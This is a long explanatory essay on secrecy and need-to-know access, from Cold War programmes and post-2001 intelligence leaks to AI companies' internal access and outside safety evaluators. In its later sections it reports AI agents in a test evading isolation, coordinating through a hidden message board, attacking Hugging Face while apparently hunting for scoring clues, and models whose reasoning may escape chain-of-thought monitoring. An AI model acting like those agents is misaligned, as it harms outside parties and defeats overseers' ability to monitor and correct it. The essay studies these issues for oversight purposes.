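The Corona programme shows that a small group working in great secrecy can also find and correct its mistakes. President Dwight Eisenhower approved it in February 1958 to photograph the Soviet Union from space. The CIA and the Air Force jointly ran it and told the public that the launches were part of a scientific programme called Discoverer. Each satellite was supposed to drop its exposed film in a capsule, and an aircraft would catch the capsule as it parachuted down near Hawaii.

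From early 1959 one flight after another failed. Some satellites never reached orbit, and on others the camera broke down or the capsule was lost. In August 1960, after about a dozen failures, the team recovered a test capsule without film and, the following week, a capsule containing photographs. That one roll of film covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined.

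Richard Bissell, the CIA officer in charge, later recalled how discouraging it was to have so little evidence about why a satellite had failed. After a bad test flight, engineers can question the pilot or take the aircraft apart. The satellite team had only the measurements sent by radio, so they had to guess the cause and launch another satellite to find out whether they were right.

But the people on the access list, who included the makers of the camera, film, spacecraft and capsule, could see the whole problem. The film in the early cameras had an acetate base, which tore in the vacuum of space and jammed the mechanism. Eastman Kodak, which made the film, developed a tougher polyester base, and in April 1960 a camera ran through its whole supply of film. Kodak's engineers could work on the right problem because they knew where the film would be used. If the managers had treated Kodak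 as the Manhattan Project treated its suppliers of raw materials, the company might have received an unexplained order for stronger film and tested it in ordinary air.

Corona's managers kept information from outsiders but placed few limits on sharing it within the project. Los Alamos did something similar on a far larger scale. The hostage rescue task force, like Corona, was small and kept its secret very well, but its planners separated the pilots from the forecasters.

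Corona also had an advantage unrelated to access. Its errors were obvious, because no film came back, and the team could try again within weeks without endangering a crew. The rod effect at Chernobyl did no visible harm until several unusual conditions occurred together, and the hostage rescuers had only one attempt. A team can find its mistakes with few reviewers when each failure is obvious and it can readily try again, but reviewers matter more when the first clear sign of an error may be a disaster.

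Openly run American rocket programs also failed often in those years, so Corona's dozen failures don't prove that secrecy slowed it down. There was also no unclassified spy satellite to compare it with. More outside engineers might have found the faults sooner, but they might also have told the Soviet Union what to look for.

### Why failures are a biased sample

Officials order inquiries when something has gone wrong but seldom when a mission has succeeded, so nobody knows how often successful programmes kept pilots from talking to forecasters or relied on a single lawyer.

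To tell whether blocked information is connected with failure, investigators have to study successful programmes as well as failed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 secret programmes use strict compartments and 20 of them fail, and that the rules blocked important information in 15 of the 20 failures. If the rules also blocked important information in 135 of the 180 successes, the proportion is 75 per cent in both groups, and blocked information has no visible connection with failure. If this happened in only 18 of the successes, then 45 per cent of the programmes with blocked information failed, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

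Hindsight adds to the problem. Holloway's group could see every document, could question anyone in the Defense Department, and already knew that dust had mattered. Before the mission, the same table was one item among many in a long plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers acknowledged that much of their criticism came from hindsight. They were also looking for possible improvements, so they were bound to find more faults than a neutral historian would.

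Other omissions may make compartments look safer than they are. An error that causes no visible failure seldom gets an inquiry, and the public may never see the inquiries that are held. The dispute over the A-12's stealth technology ended without an answer because the evidence was secret. The benefits of compartments are just as hard to count, because there is no accident to investigate when an enemy fails to learn a secret.

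Open organisations also fail to pass on warnings. In January 1986, engineers at a company that made rockets for the space shuttle Challenger advised against launching it in cold weather. No need-to-know rule kept this advice from the senior NASA officials who made the final decision, but they did not hear about it, and seven astronauts died. Some of the failures in secret programmes would presumably have happened without compartments too.

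Better evidence would come from organisations that changed their access rules while their work stayed much the same. Of these cases, the Justice Department came closest when it replaced one reader with two, but that was a single change, and the people changed as well as the rules.

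## What happened when US intelligence agencies widened access after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators found that different US agencies had held separate facts about two of the hijackers. Congress and the agencies responded by changing the rules so that many more people could read other agencies' secrets. Two junior members of the armed forces later leaked large amounts of the material they could read. These leaks are well documented, but nobody seems to have counted the errors that people caught because of wider access.

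### What the agencies knew about Hazmi and Mihdhar

Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA had tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur, and it knew he had a US visa. He then flew to Bangkok, where the authorities got word too late to follow him. Officials also learned that one of his companions was called Alhazmi, but they did not recognize the name. The NSA had information that would have helped identify him, but nobody asked for it. In March CIA officers learned that Hazmi had gone on to Los Angeles, but the CIA did not have either man watchlisted until August 2001.

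Even then the search went slowly. An FBI agent investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship Cole asked to help find Mihdhar. An FBI analyst told him he couldn't, because he worked on a criminal case and the lead came from intelligence. Investigators later concluded that she had misunderstood the rules. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found four occasions in 2001 when the CIA, the FBI or both could have renewed the search for the two men.

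In *How to Do It?* (2004), its report's chapter on reorganising the government, the commission traced such failures to the need-to-know rule. Sometimes a fact was available but nobody requested it, as with the NSA's information on Hazmi. In other cases an agency sent the fact only through a restricted channel, or refused a request for it. The commissioners objected that the rule assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. They also pointed out that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

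But the commissioners thought the problem was broader than information sharing. Nobody had been firmly in charge of the case, with the power to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government and assign the work. Even if every CIA officer had been able to search the NSA's files, Hazmi's name might still have gone unnoticed because nobody had been assigned to look for it.

The 9/11 Commission recommended a national counterterrorism centre, where people from different agencies would analyse intelligence and plan operations together. It also wanted agencies to feel a duty to share information instead of acting as its owners. Whoever wrote an intelligence report would separate the facts from the methods used to get them, and circulate a version that as many people as possible could read. Anyone who needed more could ask for it. Access would depend on the network's rules, and a log would record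 the request.

### Half a million possible readers

Congress loosened the legal separation between intelligence and criminal investigations in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a director of national intelligence, gave the new counterterrorism centre a basis in law, and called for technology to match people's access to their roles. A 2007 law required military and intelligence agencies to install tools for auditing use of their classified systems. Some secrets, including the surveillance program begun in 2001, stayed restricted to short lists of people.

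After 2001, the State Department gave other agencies wider access to its cables, the reports and instructions that pass between Washington and American embassies. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies asked for the cables and paid to put them on SIPRNet, the military's network for information classified up to Secret. The database began in 2006, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). Because of design flaws and user confusion, it filled with material that nobody had meant to share outside the department.

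In *Joint Statement for the Record*, Takai and Ferguson (2011) told the Senate on behalf of the Defense Department that SIPRNet had between 400,000 and 500,000 military users at about 2,000 locations. All of them had a Secret clearance. Some sites on the network required passwords, but much of the data had few or no controls, so in practice anyone with a clearance and a connection could often see data without showing a need to know.

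With this many users, a leak was likely. At the lowest of Grimes's estimates, about 4 leaks per million people per year, 500,000 users would produce an average of two leaks a year, with an 86 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. The estimate is crude, and many users probably never opened the cable database, but anyone who did could copy all of it.

### Manning and the cables

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army private who analysed intelligence in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables onto compact discs and passed them to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents. *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, records a March 2011 hearing on the leak. At the hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked how a private could have reached cables about countries unrelated to the private's work.

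Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's head of management, said his department could not decide which individuals in 65 other agencies should see each cable, so it left that decision to the agencies that received them. The Defense Department mostly did not decide who needed to see the cables it received. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, said "we took a risk" because the military had wanted soldiers in war zones to be able to search any database and move information quickly.

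Manning needed much secret information about Iraq but didn't need most of the cables. Limiting access by role would probably have protected much of the cable database. It might not have protected the roughly 400,000 military reports from Iraq that WikiLeaks also published, since an analyst there could have had good reason to search them. Takai and Ferguson said such limits could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but conceded that intelligence analysts would still need enormous amounts of data.

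Collins was also baffled that nobody had noticed more than a quarter of a million downloads in less than two months, or over 4,000 a day. Ferguson explained that about 40 per cent of military systems in the continental United States had the relevant security software by then, but that it was not available in the war zone, where the computers were a mix of different systems. The military had already blocked thumb drives, but not compact discs.

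The State Department cut off SIPRNet's access to the database in November 2010 but continued to share cables in other ways. Kennedy (2011), in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*, told senators that the database remained available on JWICS, a more restricted network for Top Secret material, and that the department still sent cables automatically to more than 65 agencies. He said that while the department was posting the 250,000 cables, it had distributed 2.4 million through other channels. The Defense Department disabled copying to removable media on about 88 per cent of its SIPRNet machines and put strict controls on the rest, such as requiring two people to be present.

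No one measured what wider access to the cables had achieved. At the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman cited examples of successful sharing, including a North Carolina chemical supplier that told the FBI about suspicious purchases by a student who was building bombs. Senator Susan Collins mentioned a foiled plot against the New York subway. As the senators described them, neither success depended on the cable database. Collins also named failures that had occurred despite the reforms. In one, the Army was unaware of messages between one of its officers and a terrorist suspect before the officer shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood.

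After the withdrawal, the State Department could have asked the users who lost access what they had used the cables for and whether they now missed anything important. If few had complained, that would have been some evidence that giving hundreds of thousands of people access had brought little benefit, although users wouldn't have complained about missing cables they didn't know existed.

President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after a White House review prompted by the leak. The order required agencies that used classified networks to put a senior official in charge of both sharing and protecting information, and to set up programmes to detect insiders who might misuse their access. It also created an interagency task force on insider threats. The order kept wider sharing as a goal and relied on closer monitoring to make it safer. Less than two years later Edward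 Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents.

### Teixeira and the people who maintain the network

Support staff often have access to more secrets than the people they support, because they maintain the computers everyone else uses. Jack Teixeira, a young computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance and access to JWICS so that he could maintain it. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the FBI believed he began posting secrets on the chat service Discord as early as February 2022. He first typed out passages, and later posted photographs of documents he had taken home. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty in 2024.

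The inspector general found that computer staff like Teixeira needed access to the system but not to the intelligence stored on it. Many people in the unit thought that a clearance and a login entitled them to whatever they could find. Engineers can sometimes separate the two kinds of access, for example by encrypting documents so that a technician can repair a server without being able to read them.

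The unit had also encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered. Feynman had reasoned similarly when he told the punched-card team at Los Alamos what they were calculating. But his recruits needed only one explanation of the problem they were working on, while the technicians heard secrets regularly. The Air Force Inspector General judged that the briefings contained more highly classified information than the staff needed to understand the mission, and that they made it harder to question anyone's need to know. No one appears to have measured whether the briefings improved network maintenance.

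Colleagues saw Teixeira reading intelligence on the network in the summer of 2022 and copying information onto a note that September. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked that he had. In October he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and in January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again. Supervisors twice ordered him to stop and wrote internal memos, but they did not give security officials a full account. Some feared that those officials would overreact.

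The inspector general concluded that a full report would probably have shortened the leak by several months. It could not have prevented the first posts if the FBI had the date right. On night shifts, a crew of three often had the building to themselves, one of them could work alone for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed.

### A budget of risk instead of a list

In its 2004 report *Horizontal Integration*, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department, proposed a more flexible alternative to access lists, which can only grant or refuse access. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel thought it was a mistake to minimise risk, because the only way to have no risk is to stop working. The panel said the government should decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, then share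 as much as possible without exceeding that figure.

The panel also thought the old rules were leading people to work around the classification system. Officials sometimes gave documents too low a classification to make them easier to carry to meetings. In Iraq the military treated video from Predator drones as unclassified and protected it with improvised procedures.

Under this approach, an agency weighs the risk of each act of access as well as the sensitivity of the document. Showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy, as The Washington Times (2004) reported from the study. An agency could set how many tokens each act uses and give every user or unit a yearly budget. Managers could hand out the tokens themselves or let people trade them. *Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control*, a patent for a related system, covers both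 methods.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An agency with 100 analysts decides it can accept an average loss of ten documents a year. One token represents a one-in-a-million chance of losing one document, so the agency can issue ten million tokens, or 100,000 to each analyst. Reading a document on screen uses 10 tokens, and taking a copy uses 200. An analyst who reads 20 documents on each of 250 working days uses 50,000 tokens, which leaves enough for 250 copies.

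If she suspects that another unit's files contain the answer to a problem, she can look at 100 of them for 1,000 tokens, without first persuading an official that she needs them. Copying 250,000 cables would take 50 million tokens, five times the whole agency's budget, and her own tokens would cover 500 copies. She could do more damage by using them to view 10,000 documents on screen and photographing each one, but that is still only 4 per cent of the number Manning took.

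The prices would be guesses, since nobody knows how likely a particular analyst is to leak. Average losses also don't show how bad a single leak could be. If all 100 analysts spent their tokens on reading, and a leaker gave away everything she had read, an average loss of ten documents a year could mean losing 10,000 at once about every thousand years. Adding up the prices of separate documents also ignores what a reader could learn by combining them.

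No American agency is publicly known to have adopted token budgets. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) reports that researchers at IBM and the Defense Department experimented with ways to calculate the risk of giving someone access. But the intelligence agencies' technical standard, ODNI's *Need-To-Know Access Control Encoding Specification*, matches tags on the data to attributes of the user, which is closer to an automated access list than to a budget. Secrecy News noted at the time that JASON had not considered how the existing system served agencies' political and bureaucratic interests, or the obstacles to changing it.

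### Watching what people read

Agencies have put more effort into keeping access fairly broad and logging how people use it. An alarm set at 500 documents a day would almost certainly have caught Manning early. Unlike a token budget, a log does not discourage analysts from following hunches, but the documents may be gone by the time someone sees the alarm. An agency could combine the two by logging what people read on screen without limiting it, and rationing only copies.

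Counting documents works less well against someone who takes a few at a time, as Teixeira did. Software would have to detect that a technician was reading war reports unrelated to his job, and it would raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one innocent user in a thousand on a network of 500,000, security staff trying to find two leakers would have to investigate about 500 false suspects. In Teixeira's case, people failed to act properly even on what they had seen themselves.

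Another option is to let people learn that a document exists without letting them read it. The Markle Foundation, whose task force had influenced the 9/11 Commission, called this discoverability. Users can search for selected details, such as names, places and dates, but have to request the underlying information. After the Manning leak, Kennedy described a similar plan for a database in which a search would show a cable's subject line but not its text. Someone who searched for Alhazmi in such a system in January 2000 might have learned that the NSA had information about him. The system would have exposed much less than an open database, though even a subject line can reveal a secret, and somebody would still have had to search for the name.

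Recent official changes have been more modest. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure* records that the service revised its procedures on need to know and classified access after Teixeira's arrest. The Pentagon's 2024 policy on space programs and its 2025 manual for special access programs allow somewhat wider access, but the manual still relies on lists of named people. None of these changes came with a published estimate of how many leaks the government would tolerate or how many errors go unnoticed because of its access lists.

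## What AI companies keep secret from their own staff and from safety reviewers

AI companies set their own access rules because their designs are trade secrets, not classified information. OpenAI has limited some projects to listed staff but has let engineers read much of its other code. Outside safety reviewers have to negotiate their access. In 2026, they argued with OpenAI and Anthropic about what they could see and how much of it they could publish.

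### Tents and a shared repository

By July 2025 OpenAI had adopted a strict need-to-know rule known as information tenting. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, staff could use or discuss a project's material only after the company had formally read them in, and even senior people could not see each other's projects. OpenAI also moved sensitive work to isolated, offline systems.

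Fear of foreign spies was one motive for OpenAI's "tenting", the practice of limiting information about a project to selected staff. OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek, a Chinese company, of imitating its models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. OpenAI denied that it was responding to any particular breach. City AM reported that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but its article gives no example of a mistake that tenting hid.

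In November 2026, a Reuters story carried by NDTV described a much more open company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, and had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

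OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the weights and other critical details of its models. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI restricts access to a few projects and keeps the rest in the monorepo. The five people evidently thought that some of what remained there was sensitive too. One of them agreed with OpenAI that the company has since restricted access, so fewer people can probably see such work now than when the five formed their views.

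A shared repository should help people find errors, because an engineer who suspects a fault in another team's code can read it without asking. But three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the sealed environments in which researchers test new models. They said employees often modified the tools, sometimes without anyone checking the changes. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. If the three are right, hundreds of engineers may have been able to read a tool's code (a large m in the formula for catching errors) while none of them had the job of checking it (a q close to zero).

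### What a thief gains from broad access

An outsider broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which summarises a New York Times report. The model weights were apparently safe, but employees used these channels to discuss how the models worked.

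Researchers from Hacktron AI, a security company, said that in July 2026 they had used a model from Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and had reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them for reporting it and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

The monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, who could have copied it and then spent months looking for anything valuable. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, can now do the searching. When Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt visited OpenAI in August 2026 to study a hacking incident, the company let them run up to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute through one of its models, according to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At that rate, agents could read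 a hypothetical repository of a billion tokens in two and a half minutes. A thief with a thousandth of that speed would need about 42 hours.

The formula for leaks is based on the assumption that a leaker gives away everything they can read. This used to overstate the damage from leaking a huge repository, since the thief might never find the valuable parts, but AI agents make the assumption more realistic.

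Reviewers can use agents too, but they gain less from them than thieves do. A thief can use whatever the agents find and ignore what they miss, while a reviewer who wants to conclude that a system has no serious fault has to worry about what the agents missed. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents to read their evidence because they had to, and they report that the agents made errors and poor judgements that went unnoticed for some time.

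File permissions don't protect conversations. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI employees found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers in October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept oral communications. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

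The charge is unproven. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that prosecutors allege the engineer used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met. According to a court filing, he also used an employee AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Few companies would hide a room's capacity or a colleague's calendar from their engineers. But someone who can question an AI assistant about all such records can quickly combine them into a plan, much as the Manhattan Project's security officers feared an enemy would combine names and places that people let slip.

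OpenAI responded in August 2026 by moving a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that companies in such a close race will accept the delay that security requires. He wrote that their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

### What Anthropic and Google have disclosed

Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators give indirect evidence of what its own staff can see. In October 2026 it gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model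 architecture. So Anthropic's risk staff can apparently ask colleagues about most technical subjects. It is unclear from the rules whether those staff may see the architecture.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract employees. Oppenheimer promised his recruits free discussion for a similar reason. In late October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contact information and basic user account records, but this does not settle whether Cathedral also read the technical discussions. If it did, Anthropic had a weakness like the one an intruder found at OpenAI in 2023. In November OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would test its defences, according to Mediafax's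 *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026).

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, had access to confidential information about the company's supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors said he began uploading hundreds of files to a personal account in 2022, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. He avoided detection at first by copying the files into a note-taking program and converting them to PDFs. When the FBI arrested him in 2024, a Google spokesman said the company had "strict safeguards" against the theft of trade secrets, as SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) reports. The spokesman did not explain which employees of Google, or of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, may read which information.

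A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026. If he needed the data centre files for his work, he would have had access to them even under a need-to-know rule, as Fuchs would have had to his calculations. Closer monitoring of what employees copy would have been more useful, because Google took more than a year to notice.

### Weights, architecture and safety evidence

How much secrecy hinders reviewers depends on what a company hides. Hiding the weights hinders them least, because they can run most tests of behaviour by giving the model questions and tasks and studying its answers, while the weights stay on the company's computers.

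This access still carries some risk, because anyone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them for distillation. A company can limit how many questions each person asks, but a thorough review may need many. It can also watch for unusual patterns of use, which is easier with a handful of named reviewers than with millions of customers.

Architecture is harder to handle because it can determine whether people can follow a model's reasoning. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced models that work through a problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text sometimes contains a plan to cheat or break a rule, so a person or another program can monitor it for warning signs. A different architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

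In the summer of 2026, some AI-company workers discussed efforts to build models whose thinking is hard to monitor, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", although he too worried about an industry race to build models that nobody can monitor. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right about Astra, because the relevant details of its design were secret.

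Reviewers might learn some of what they need without seeing the model's design. They could give the model increasingly difficult problems, have it answer without writing anything first, and record the hardest it can solve. A large improvement between versions would suggest that the new version does more reasoning without writing it down. But reviewers could not tell from this test what caused the improvement or how the next architecture will behave.

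Reviewers most need safety evidence. Much of it would be of little use to a thief, but it can contain fragments of other secrets. When Wijk and colleagues reported on the hacking incident, their private version for OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the models' chains of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures from their description of the transcripts and part of the name that one agent had given itself. A company therefore can't release a whole transcript just because it is safety evidence, but it can remove a number or a name and let reviewers read the rest.

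### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed public record of a company showing internal evidence to outsiders concerns a test OpenAI ran in July 2026. It tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

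On 28 July METR published its view that a thorough outside inquiry into such an incident requires investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The next day METR reached an agreement with OpenAI that provided only part of this access.

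OpenAI wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, the OpenAI researcher who became METR's main technical contact, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about what the agents did and why, and to events from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI had disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and had continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine those events.

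Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, did the work at OpenAI's premises. They could request data but had no direct access to the systems that held it. They couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant nobody could recreate the conditions of the attack to see whether the model behaved the same way.

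The original plan gave the investigators two days. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and provided 1,196 transcripts, which came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

The extra transcripts corrected at least one misunderstanding. The term PHASEONE kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the investigators had thought it was a stage in a project. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. They had missed this agent's central role because they had too little of the evidence, and reading the first 285 transcripts more carefully might not have revealed it.

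The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from a copy of the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of relevant activity on the board. The check was possible because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events, so anyone hiding an agent's transcript would also have had to remove its messages from the board. The investigators could not do this check for the months outside the agreement.

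OpenAI says it hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings of its own investigation. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and the agreement did not cover checking the report's claims. OpenAI used their findings in its analysis, so information flowed more freely from the reviewers to the company than the other way. The investigators still praised the access they eventually got and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

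### Three dismissals and two accounts of them

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its security staff had questioned them after The Information published a story about Astra, and had asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had talked with Greenblatt using disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging service. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that companies avoid architectures that hide a model's reasoning, and Balesni had written a similar one inside OpenAI.

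OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a note in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They insist the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

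The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from it first. He also says OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the source for The Information, which Greenblatt denies.

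Wang's case involves a different failure of access control. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She also says that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove this access, that it never did, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons, including protecting the privacy of the people involved and not revealing the same secrets again. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong may fear the same treatment and tell evaluators less than the rules allow. In an open letter, the three said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in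 open letter*. They are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has measured the effect. Still, the incentive to say too little resembles the one the 9/11 Commission found in intelligence agencies.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff should deal with auditors. OpenAI would also benefit from such rules, because an employee who broke them could not plausibly claim to have been confused.

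OpenAI had also fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had warned in a 2023 memo that China could infiltrate OpenAI. He wanted tighter security, whereas the researchers fired in 2026 wanted the company to be more open with evaluators. Aschenbrenner called his dismissal political, and OpenAI said it was unrelated to his criticism.

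### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But as recently as 5 October, the two companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, two people told Reuters. The companies feared that embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees, would carry its secrets to rivals.

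Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

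One proposed precaution was for company employees to watch the embedded team at work. An observer could stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but might also make employees less frank in interviews.

On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms it was developing. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
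|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers may publicly dispute a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it hides. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's rights after that review. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six people have company computers and office space, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and the company's practices.

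These terms give the most freedom to evaluators whom Anthropic already trusts. A newcomer needs the company's permission to publish an embarrassing finding, but may be the person most likely to notice what everyone else has come to accept. Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can choose who examines it.

Six extra readers add little risk if they are as reliable as employees. At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent per person per year, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 0.6 per cent a year. Anthropic still withholds architecture details from them, which it considers especially likely to leak. This protects a valuable secret but makes it harder for METR to warn that a planned architecture will make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR's team may have to discover the problem from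 the finished model, when it would be harder to fix.

### What METR says about redactions

METR has tried to make redactions less damaging by reading the unredacted text and telling the public whether the missing parts matter. It did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR received both the redacted and unredacted versions, and Anthropic asked it to consider the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and transparency, and whether the redactions affected any disagreement between METR and the company.

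The redacted passages covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the status of some internal research. METR judged that publishing them would have helped competitors and done little or nothing for safety. Only two redactions mattered to METR's own conclusions: an estimate of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of what it had shared. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that METR found it persuasive, but they don't know the numbers.

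Access also helped METR find faults in the report. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic's corrections explain part of the drop, though the lists don't match exactly because METR added some issues between versions. None of the problems was serious enough to change the main conclusion. One remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim without stating it in its chain of thought.

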